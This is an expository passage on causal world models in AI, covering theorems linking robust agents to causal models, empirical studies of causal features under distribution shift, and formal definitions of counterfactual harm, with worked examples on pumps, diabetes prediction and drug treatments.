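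Theorem 1 concerns agents that make the best possible decisions. If we know an agent's optimal policies for every mixture of local interventions, we can work out the causal model of everything that influences the score, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. This holds for almost all decision tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the score by changing the environment and no single policy is best in every environment. Without the second condition, an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing and would not need to learn anything.

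The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent in one of the two factories has to report whether the pump is running, without seeing the lever. It scores 2 points for correctly reporting "running", 1 point for correctly reporting "stopped", and nothing for a mistake. If p is the probability that the pump is running, "running" is the better report when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3.

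Now we tell the agent that someone has intervened. With probability q, they put the lever up and left the pump alone. Otherwise, they stopped the pump at its motor. The pump is then running with probability q × r, where r is the probability that it runs when someone puts the lever up. The value of r is 0.9 if the lever is a switch and 0.5 if it is an indicator.

The agent reports "stopped" when q is small and changes to "running" once q × r passes 1/3, which happens at q = 0.37 for a switch and q = 0.67 for an indicator. We can therefore work out r from the agent's reports alone, as 1/(3q) at the value of q where the report changes. A similar test with the lever down gives 0.1 for a switch and 0.5 for an indicator. If the results for up and down differ, the lever influences the pump. For longer chains of causes, Richens and Everitt begin with the variables that affect the score directly and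 work backwards.

Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. If an agent's regret never exceeds δ, we can still recover an approximate causal model, and for small δ the model's errors grow in proportion to δ. This model may omit weak causal links, but it will not include links that do not exist.

In the factory, an agent with some regret may change its report too early or too late. With regret of up to 0.1 points, the change may come from q = 0.33 to 0.41 for a switch and from 0.60 to 0.73 for an indicator, so we can still tell the two apart. With regret of up to 0.3 points, the ranges become 0.26 to 0.48 and 0.47 to 0.87, which overlap slightly, so this test will not always give an answer.

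Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. They allowed the agent regret of up to 30% of the difference in average score between its two options and still identified the right causal structure in about 90% of cases. Even an agent that chooses fairly poorly can therefore reveal a good deal about causes, at least when there are only two variables and we know its scoring rule.

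Theorem 3 is the converse. Given an accurate causal model that includes all the common causes, one can find the best decision after any known change by calculating each option's average score and choosing the highest. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to its errors. The model also works for any other score that depends on the same variables.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a new ward, where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She cannot learn by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse. To do well, she must already know roughly how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms. They argue that a medical AI with the same ability would need a causal model of similar accuracy.

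### How much the theorems assume

Theorems 1 and 2 require an agent to cope with local interventions on every variable in its environment and with every mixture of those interventions. No real doctor does well on every possible ward, and a system can do useful work while handling far fewer changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes will have learned part of the causal model. This seems plausible, and it suggests a more modest reading of the result, in which the range of changes an agent can handle limits how much of the causal model it could be missing.

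Agents in these theorems also know what has changed. This assumption doesn't weaken the proof that a causal model is necessary, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it must have learned at least as much. But real agents have to find out about changes through their own senses. The sepsis alert in Michigan, for example, received no announcement about Covid-19. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, the post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls the theorems' setup unnatural because the agent receives the news directly, as if it had a sense organ outside the world.

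An agent that can gather new data after a change can correct a poor model, but causal knowledge may still help it learn faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that, for pairs of variables, a causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the change affects the cause.

The condition that decisions must not affect the score through the environment excludes many tasks. Classifying an image meets it, but sending a pneumonia patient home does not, because the decision changes the patient's chance of survival. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without this condition. It covers, for example, robots that handle tools and move through a factory. In some cases, researchers can work out the best policies for all the other agents in the same environment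 from one robust agent.

That version also has demanding conditions. In a shorter account of the method, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the agent's decisions are optimal and that the observer already knows the scoring rule and which variables are most closely connected to the decision. They were still working on the case that matters for any system a hospital might buy, in which agents make mistakes.

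### Agents that act over many steps

A household robot makes a long series of choices, each of which changes what it faces next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents like this. In their setting, the agent always sees the full state of its environment, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent receives goals that may involve up to n steps in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that an observer can then recover the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

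√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a robot's grip works half the time, and the robot's success rate on its goals is never more than 10% below the best possible. Then its model's estimate of how often the grip works is off by at most 0.25 if the robot can handle goals of 10 steps, and by at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. So an agent that succeeds at longer tasks must have a more accurate model of what its actions do.

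The method again looks for a switching point. Before the robot starts, it has to choose whether its goal is for the grip to work at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. If the robot chooses "more than k" until k reaches about 70 and "at most k" after that, its choices imply that the grip works about 70% of the time.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals do not need such a model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the probabilities are, so we cannot infer anything about those probabilities from its choices.

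They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the worst-case condition is stricter than necessary. Two later papers relax it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) checks an agent's model one transition at a time, using its performance on a subset of goals.

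The other paper, Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), replaces worst-case regret with average regret and treats each goal as a bet between two options. Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. An agent that picks the worse option in a fraction w of cases gives up about 0.89w of the success it could have had, so low average regret means that it rarely picks the worse one. The results also cover agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. When part of the environment is hidden, different underlying mechanisms can look the same to the agent, so an observer can't generally recover them. But Nayebi shows that the agent must keep a memory that separates past histories with clearly different futures. This requirement covers only the distinctions that the agent's tasks test, and no theorem of this kind can show that an agent has learned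 any others.

Success at many tasks in one environment is weaker evidence about new environments than it may appear. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. In their example, one variable influences another within the same time step. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal in that environment if it knows how each action changes the two variables together. It needs to know which variable influences the other only if someone alters one of them. Similarly, a system that follows every instruction well in the factory where it trained could still fail when someone changes a machine's settings.

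### Information without explanation

Richens and Everitt describe the policies of an agent that meets their conditions as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Anyone who has the policies can answer any question about interventions that someone with the model could answer. This doesn't imply that the agent itself can state a causal model or explain anything.

A variant of LOOK-UP shows the difference. Its table lists the best report on the pump for every intervention and mixture that someone might announce. The table meets the condition of Theorem 1, so we could work out from its entries whether the lever is a switch. But it has no entry for the question of why the pump stopped. Whoever compiled the table must have known how the factory works or tried out the changes, but the table doesn't contain that knowledge in a form that could answer the question.

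For this reason, the Alignment Forum post argues that the term "world model" is misleading, because having a world model means that an agent's thinking uses some part that represents the world, whereas the theorems concern only behaviour. The post compares them with a classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, an economist can construct a utility function that fits those choices, but this does not show that the person calculates utilities. Richens and colleagues accept much of this about their own result. They write that it establishes that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

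To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment on a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. This is much better evidence that the system uses a model than good predictions alone, although it comes from a game with simple and fully known rules.

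The theorems also cover only Pearl's level of doing, which concerns the effects of interventions. Nayebi proves that even an agent that performs optimally on all the test goals may lack the information to answer strict counterfactual questions. Such an agent can choose treatments perfectly and still not know whether Mary's headache would have gone away without the aspirin. This matters if harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

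### From reliability to understanding and back

Theorems 1 and 2 show that if an agent is reliable under a very wide set of changes, its policies contain a causal model. The argument for trusting systems because they understand why things happen depends on the converse, that such understanding makes a system reliable, and the theorems do not prove this.

Theorem 3 does prove the direction the argument needs, but it shows only that good decisions can be calculated from an accurate model. To benefit, a system must have such a model, find out what has changed, and base its decisions on the calculation. The mechanic may know that the lever is an indicator, but if nobody tells her that a visitor has been moving it, she will see it down, conclude that the pump has probably stopped, and open the casing. The same causal model works for any score, so it would help a system with a harmful goal just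 as much.

Theorems 1 and 2 are more useful as grounds for distrust than for trust. If a system is wrong about a strong causal link that affects its score, it will have high regret under at least one change. A tester who finds that a system treats the indicator as a switch therefore has good reason not to rely on the system once people start moving the lever. A failure to explain is much weaker evidence against a system, because the table of best reports explains nothing, yet no system does better. Where few things change, a system may not need a causal model at all. In either factory, reading the pump's state off the lever works 90% of the time as long as nobody interferes.

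## Whether causal knowledge improves prediction in new settings

How much causal knowledge improves predictions depends on how badly a new setting disrupts the associations a model has learned. Richens and Everitt's theorems don't establish how much it helps in practice, because a model in use meets only a few of the changes the theorems cover. Researchers have tested this by training models on one region or group of people and measuring their accuracy on another. In these tests, causal knowledge has so far helped less than many of them expected.

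### Why causes should travel better than correlations

Excess weight raises the risk of diabetes through processes in the body that should work in much the same way in different cities. The link between diabetes and a recent cholesterol test is probably less stable, because it depends on whom local doctors test. Many researchers expect the relationship between an outcome and its causes to stay the same from place to place, while other correlations change. They call this the *invariance of causal mechanisms*. More precisely, P(outcome | all its direct causes) should not change when someone intervenes on anything other than the outcome itself.

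A *causal feature* is an input that influences the outcome. If causal mechanisms stay the same across settings, a model that uses only causal features should predict better in new settings than one that uses every available correlation.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the guarantee behind this idea. Imagine every setting that someone could produce by intervening on the features, however extreme. Score each possible model by its average error in whichever of these settings is worst for it. A model f_c that correctly relates the outcome to its direct causes has the best possible score:

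max over settings of error(f_c) = min over all models f of [max over settings of error(f)]

Suppose a model predicts diabetes partly from high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause. Its predictions will be wrong if everyone in the new city takes drugs that lower blood pressure, and a strong enough intervention can make its error arbitrarily large. The causal model's error comes only from what the causes don't explain, so intervening on the features doesn't change it.

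The guarantee holds only if the data include all the direct causes of the outcome and the new setting doesn't change the mechanism that produces it. It also concerns only the model's accuracy in the worst-case setting. If the new city is much like the old one, blood pressure will still help predict the outcome, and a model that uses it may be far more accurate than the causal one.

### Sixteen tests on real data

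To see whether causal features help in practice, Nastl and Hardt collected 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set covered several domains, such as regions, schools or racial groups. They trained models on some domains, then tested them on new cases from those domains and on a domain left out of training. In one task, they trained models to predict income using data from most of the United States, then tested them on people in New England.

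For each task, they sorted the features using published research and, for some medical tasks, a practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. In the diabetes task, four of the 25 features met both conditions: sex, education, marital status and having been a smoker.

Obesity did not count as clearly causal, because people who learn they have diabetes may change their diet, and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. It went into a wider group of "arguably causal" features, along with exercise, income and alcohol. High blood pressure, heart disease and strokes counted as effects of diabetes, as did health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages people to get it.

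On all 16 tasks, allowing for sampling error, the models that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causal features, both in the original domains and in the new one. The causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain on seven tasks. They lost less on only one, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the most common outcome for everybody.

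*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a similar collection of data sets. Its average results for a standard method that combines many decision trees show where the difference comes from.

| Features used | Accuracy in original domains | Accuracy in new domain | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
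| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features gains only 0.3 points in the new domain, and with a neural network it loses half a point. The strict causal models were weak largely because they used so few features. A diabetes model that excludes weight is missing one of the disease's main causes, so it doesn't meet the conditions of the guarantee. These results are strong evidence against discarding a feature because its causal role is uncertain, but weaker evidence that features with no causal role help.

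Better evidence for that comes from five tasks in which Nastl and Hardt could identify features that were effects of the outcome. Used alone, these features predicted no better than always choosing the most common outcome, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks.

A feature that doesn't improve accuracy on its own can improve it in combination with others, because accuracy depends on which side of 50% a probability falls. Suppose one in eight people has diabetes, rising to one in four among those with high blood pressure. A model given only blood pressure will predict "no diabetes" for everyone. But if the model is also given that someone is 65 and obese, high blood pressure may raise the probability above 50%.

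Nastl and Hardt stress that their findings do not contradict the theory. They think its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that people who recommend causal methods should produce real data sets on which the methods succeed. They add that the findings may not surprise social scientists, who rarely expect causes to work the same way everywhere. Smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California.

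They also suggest a simple reason why using everything works. If a new domain contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, as in the baker's week of large loaves, the best prediction for each case stays the same, so the best model for the old domain is also the best for the new one.

### Methods that search for stable relationships

Sorting features by hand is slow and open to dispute, so researchers have designed training methods that look for stable relationships automatically. *Invariant risk minimization* seeks a summary of the features for which the same final predictor is best in every training domain. *Risk extrapolation* penalises a model whose error varies across training domains. Both rest on the idea that relationships that hold equally well in every domain are probably causal.

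Nastl and Hardt tried five methods of this type on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Programs that infer causes directly from data did little better. Most usually failed to identify any causes, and one identified working few weeks in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

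The guarantees for these methods depend on conditions that developers can rarely check. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantees typically assume a large and varied set of training domains, or some knowledge of the new domain. With only a few training domains, nobody can tell whether a relationship that holds in all of them will hold in a new one.

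*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports tests on coloured images of handwritten digits, in which colour was correlated with one label in some domains and with the opposite label in another. Models trained only on domains with the same correlation did badly where it was reversed, and adding another training domain of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Adding a domain with the reversed correlation brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, so in this case models needed training data in which the correlation failed before they stopped relying on it.

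Domain generalization methods sometimes help. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added misleading correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test data. The methods did noticeably better than ordinary training only when the correlation was so strong that the ordinary model relied on it completely and scored worse than chance. Even then, they fell well short of a model trained on data without the correlation.

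Causal knowledge may work better as a guide than as a filter. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that uses an approximate causal model to guide how it builds new features from existing ones. When the researchers changed the data but not the underlying mechanism, the program's performance fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based rivals. That test favours a causal approach by design, but the program also kept 91% to 95% of its performance on real census data when the place or year changed, for example from California to Texas. One of its rivals did worse on two of the three census shifts than a model that used the original features unchanged.

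### The reply: the wrong features moved

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the 16 tasks did not really test the theory. They examined the three data sets with the largest gaps between the causal models and the others, and checked how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changed between domains. The relationship changed most for many of the supposedly causal features and hardly changed for many of the other features.

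In the income task, for example, race and place of birth were classed as causal, and both shifted a great deal. One possible reason is that different regions attract different people from the same birthplace. The link between birthplace and income would then depend partly on who moves where, which the data do not record. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some features were misclassified or hidden causes were at work, and that the models with every feature predicted better because they could use stable features that the causal models lacked.

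Reddy and colleagues also blame hidden causes. A state's economic policy, for instance, may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If the data leave out the policy, the link between income and food stamps will differ from state to state, even though income affects who receives them. A non-causal feature that also depends on the policy can partly stand in for it and make predictions more stable.

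In simulated data with a known hidden cause, adding such stand-ins reduced the error. The evidence that hidden causes explain the real results is less direct. All eight data sets that Reddy and colleagues examined showed the kinds of shift that hidden causes would produce, but other changes could also produce them, and the list of likely hidden causes came from the language model GPT-4o.

The reply supports the theory better than it supports the advice to use causal features. Nastl and Hardt chose their features with some care, and if their choices were unstable, another team's might be too. Machlanski and colleagues detected the instability by comparing the old domain with the new one, which a developer cannot do if they have to choose features before seeing any data from the new domain.

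### When an association has to break

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal features do win. In a simplified version, the outcome follows

outcome = x + s·r + noise

where x is a causal feature, r is a non-causal one, and s gives the strength and direction of the association between r and the outcome. The quantities x, r and the noise are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. During training, s = 1.

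A model that uses both features learns to predict x + r. In a new setting, its error on each case is (s − 1)·r + noise, so its average squared error is 1 + (1 − s)². A model that uses only the causal feature predicts x, so its error on each case is s·r + noise and its average squared error is 1 + s².

| Association s in the new setting | Error with all features | Error with the causal feature only |
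|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The model with all the features does better until s falls below 0.5, so ignoring the association is better only if it loses more than half its strength. If the association reverses completely, the model that relied on it has two and a half times the error of the model that did not.

In the equation, r adds to the outcome as a cause would, but the threshold is the same if r only stands in for a hidden cause. Suppose keen pupils get better marks and also choose to sit near the front, so a model can use a pupil's seat to measure keenness. If a teacher then rearranges the class, keenness still affects marks, but seats no longer show who is keen. Let s be the correlation between seat and keenness in the new class. The error is 3 − 2s for the model that uses seats and 2 for the one that doesn't,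 so the two are equal at s = 0.5. If the teacher moves the least keen pupils to the front, so that s = −1, the errors are again 5 and 2.

Nastl and Hardt's own simulations support the same conclusion. Using every feature gave the best predictions in the new setting, except when a strong change affected only the features that the outcome causes.

### A few cases from the new setting

Developers often have some data from the new setting, but not enough to train a model from scratch. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) prove when partial causal knowledge helps in this situation for models that add up weighted features.

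Their example uses two causes and two symptoms to predict skin cancer, which they treat as a quantity for simplicity. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus an unexplained part with variance 1. Each symptom equals the outcome plus noise, also with variance 1. A model that uses only the causes has an average squared error of 1. Each symptom gives a noisy reading of the unexplained part, so adding one symptom cuts the error to 1/2 and adding both cuts it to 1/3.

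Suppose the new patients have a different skin tone, which shifts one symptom by t but doesn't change the other. The model that uses every feature gives the shifted symptom a weight of 1/3, so its predictions move by t/3 and its error rises to 1/3 + t²/9.

| Shift t | All features | Causes and the stable symptom | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 |
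| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1 |

The model that uses all the variables predicts best until t reaches √(3/2), about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the symptom's noise. Beyond that, the best model uses the causes and the stable symptom. The model with only the causes is never the best of the three. A causal model is more useful here for working out which symptom will stay reliable than for excluding all symptoms. The tests on the 16 tasks used causal knowledge to exclude them all.

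Data from the old setting may not reveal which symptom is unstable. If the training groups differ only in one of the causes, both symptoms look equally reliable. Kostin and colleagues show that invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation then produce the same model as ordinary training, and that the model's error grows without limit as the unstable symptom shifts.

A few labelled cases from the new setting can solve this problem. Suppose a developer has two candidate models whose errors in the new setting differ by Δ. With plenty of old data and under some technical conditions, the developer can do as well as the better candidate by using a number of new cases proportional to 1/Δ. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably do this with fewer. The developer also needs a minimum number of new cases, which grows with the number of features but does not depend on the developer's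 target error. A safeguard in their procedure keeps its error from being much higher than that of a model trained on the new cases alone.

It is therefore easier to tell which model is better after a large shift than after a moderate one. At t = 3, the model with every feature and the model with the stable symptom differ in error by 0.83. At t = 1.3, they differ by 0.02, so telling them apart takes about 40 times as many cases, although choosing the wrong one then adds little error.

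In simulations with four or eight new cases, causal knowledge helped most when the shift was medium and there were only four new cases, because it narrowed down which combinations of features to consider. It made little difference when the shift was small, because the procedure chose the model that used every feature either way. It also made little difference when the shift was large, because even without causal knowledge the procedure could try all the combinations and reject the ones that failed badly.

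Causal knowledge isn't always available. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of others, hidden causes were so common that a standard test found no stable set of features. They had to start with all 512 possible combinations of features, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

### Ordinary shifts and rare ones

In these examples, causal knowledge improves prediction only when a useful association loses more than half its strength or a symptom shifts by more than its usual noise. Such changes seem to be uncommon between American regions or survey years. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a data set reliably tests causal methods when non-causal correlations reverse or become much less informative in the new domain. They also show that when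 these correlations reverse, high accuracy in the original domain is no longer a good sign of high accuracy in the new one. If accuracy in both domains rises together across many models, the data set probably doesn't contain the kind of change that causal methods are meant to handle.

The 16 tasks are therefore good evidence about ordinary shifts from one population to another, where a developer should probably use every feature. They are much weaker evidence about rare, extreme changes. If one new setting in 100 reverses an association that a model depends on, a study of 16 independent settings has an 85% chance of including no such reversal (0.99¹⁶ = 0.85).

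Even a study that included some settings where the association reverses might not reach a different conclusion, because averages give rare events little weight. In the example with x and r, suppose 99 settings have s = 1 and one has s = −1. The model with all the features has an average error of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04, while the causal model has an error of 2 in every setting. The causal model has a lower average error only if the association reverses in more than a quarter of settings.

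For recommending films, only the average error matters, so the model with all the features is clearly better. When a system controls drug doses, an error of 2 might be tolerable and an error of 5 fatal. A hospital might accept worse predictions on ordinary days to avoid a fatal error in one setting out of 100. That choice depends on how much harm each error does, which accuracy figures don't measure.

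The causal model is not safe in every extreme setting either, because the worst-case guarantee covers any change to the features but no change to the mechanism that produces the outcome. Suppose the effect of x reverses while r stays as it was, so that the outcome is −x + r + noise. The model with all the features then has an error of 5, and the causal model has an error of 6. A new disease that changes what fever means could have this effect on a model that treats fever as a cause.

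None of the 16 tasks involved acting on a prediction, either. The models predicted who had diabetes or a low income, and nobody treated those people differently as a result. Nastl and Hardt name the pneumonia project, with its asthma rule, as a case where causal methods may be worth having. In that case, using the model causes the change that breaks the correlation, so a hospital should expect the change even if nothing like it appears in its past records.

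## Whether avoiding harm requires counterfactual reasoning

A hospital that wants as many patients as possible to survive needs to know what each treatment does on average, which it can learn from a good trial. It may need to know more if it also wants to avoid harming anyone. Philosophers usually take harming someone to mean leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so whether a treatment harmed a patient is a strict counterfactual question about that patient. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that systems that cannot answer such questions cannot reliably avoid harm.

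### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Under both treatments, 80% of patients survive.

| Of every 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
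| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

The 10 in the last row depends on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered on their own and patients who would not.

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment. A system that compares survival rates has no reason to prefer it. A trial would not distinguish the two drugs, since it would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either one. For each drug, those figures are compatible with anything from 0 to 20 patients in every 100 dying who would have lived without it. We know the number is 0 for treatment 1 because we know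 how the drug works. When it fails to cure the disease, it has no effect on it.

### Putting a price on harm

To measure harm, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a chosen *default action*, such as giving no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the chosen action)

Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the average is taken over everything that might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. An action's average advantage over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For the two treatments, that is 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1, which both equal 0.3. Someone who maximises average utility will therefore accept one more death caused by treatment in return for one more death prevented.

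To change this rate of exchange, they subtract a penalty:

harm-penalised utility = utility − λ × harm

A system that maximises this quantity accepts extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large. With any λ above zero, it chooses treatment 1.

The penalty can lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved version of treatment 2 cures 85 of every 100 patients and kills 15, of whom 7.5 would have lived untreated. With λ = 1, it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, which is less than treatment 1's 0.8. The system would choose treatment 1, and 5 more patients in every 100 would die than with the improved treatment 2.

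Penalising risk in general has a different effect from penalising harm, as Richens and colleagues show with an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice. She expects a return of $100, give or take $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the extra $10, however large the penalty. It treats losses from market swings the same as losses it causes, so with a heavy enough penalty it shrinks or cancels the investment instead. A harm-averse assistant takes the $10 only if λ, the weight it puts on harm, is about 12 or more. With a smaller λ, it multiplies Alice's stake by 20, because the average gain outweighs the penalty.

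### Objectives that depend only on what happens

A designer could build in the doctors' preference more simply, by training a system on feedback that marks deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1. This would work for these two treatments, but Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that no such solution works everywhere. Take any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, as the standard objectives in machine learning do. Some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make that objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the system is retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. The theorem applies when there is a default action and at least two alternatives, none of them so good that its worst outcome matches another's best.

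Suppose the two treatments swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Every survival rate stays the same, so new data would look like the old. The system still scores deaths after treatment 2 as worse and keeps choosing treatment 1, which now kills people who would have lived. The general proof also uses pairs of worlds with identical outcome statistics, in which different actions do the most harm. An objective that depends only on outcomes ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, so it must favour the wrong action in at least one of them.

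Theorem 4 shows that a damaging change exists for every such objective, but not how likely one is. In the proof, all the options have the same average utility, and the system must choose from a restricted set of them. The guaranteed failure therefore need not raise the number of deaths, but it does change who dies and whether they die from the disease or from the doctor's treatment.

Richens and colleagues also prove that maximising harm-penalised utility never leads to a needlessly harmful action in any environment. But this assumes the system calculates harm from a correct causal model of the new environment. After the swap, survival records would not show that the old model was wrong, and a harm-averse system that still relied on it would choose treatment 1 too. Building the correct model would require other evidence, such as post-mortems that identify allergic reactions. With that evidence,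 a system with an ordinary objective could penalise allergic deaths directly and would change treatments after the swap, although by Theorem 4 some other change in the environment would lead it to take a needlessly harmful action.

The theorem also concerns a system's objective, which is separate from the information it has. A system could have exact information about which patients would have lived untreated and still rate the treatments equally, because its objective counts only survivors.

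A cautious designer without a causal model can assume the greatest possible harm. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* points out that the share of patients who are killed by a treatment but would have lived without it cannot exceed the share who die with it or the share who survive without it. Using this upper limit in the penalty guarantees that the system is at least as cautious as intended. But the limit is 20 in 100 for both treatments, so it gives no reason to prefer treatment 1.

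### A lower dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues tested how much harm aversion matters in practice using a published model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related disorders. The model combines data from several trials to predict how much each daily dose reduces symptoms. The dose with the greatest average benefit is 19.3 mg. With harm aversion set to λ = 100 and no drug as the default, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A dose of about 16 mg, by their formula, cuts expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%.

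Those percentages obscure how little harm there was to begin with. With the published parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, while the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Roughly 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse with the drug than without it. The lower dose reduces this to about 6 in 10,000 but also lowers the average improvement by 0.2 points. Avoiding each point of harm therefore means giving up about 45 points of average benefit, which only someone with a very strong aversion to harm would accept.

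The calculation leaves out side effects, which could strengthen the case for a lower dose. It also assumes that chance variation unrelated to the drug would have affected each patient equally with and without treatment, which no trial can check.

### Harmed compared with what?

The choice of default can reverse which treatment counts as harmful. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 patients in 100. If treatment 2 is the hospital's standard care and serves as the default, treatment 1 becomes the harmful option, because 16 patients in 100 would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2.

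Richens and colleagues accept this and let whoever asks the question choose the comparison, much as a researcher chooses a control group. If a doctor's guidelines require treatment 1 and she gives a patient nothing, the natural comparison is with treatment 1, so she has harmed the patient. A passer-by with no duty of care who also does nothing has failed to help the patient but has not harmed them.

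In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose a rival definition that replaces the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. On their account, an event harms someone if her outcome falls below that level and the event caused that outcome rather than a better one. When they test for causation, they can hold some facts fixed while changing the event. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so if we compare only the two outcomes, the heart attack did him no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so it harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting only some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome,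 but Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves too much freedom to choose the routes that give the desired answer.

When a machine must choose between bad options, whether it harms someone can depend on what its action is compared with. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, and Bob suffers a milder injury than the collision would have caused. If the default action is to do nothing, the car has benefited him. If the default utility is that of being unhurt, the car has harmed him, though not "strictly", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer can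 therefore agree about the physics but disagree about which options to include.

Each side has raised problem cases for the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues object that if following guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them can never cause harm, even when a patient has a disastrous allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that the right baseline in that case is no treatment. They describe an officer who watches a soldier drown. One enemy sniper will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he does not, so the soldier dies whatever the officer does. Yet Beckers and colleagues' definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, which implies that the officer harmed the soldier by staying put.

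Under either definition, a system needs a causal model and a judgement about what to compare the outcome with. Learning more about causes does not settle that comparison, because it can depend on local custom. For example, a waiter in the United States can expect a tip that may be a pleasant surprise to a waiter in Europe.

### What the same data can show

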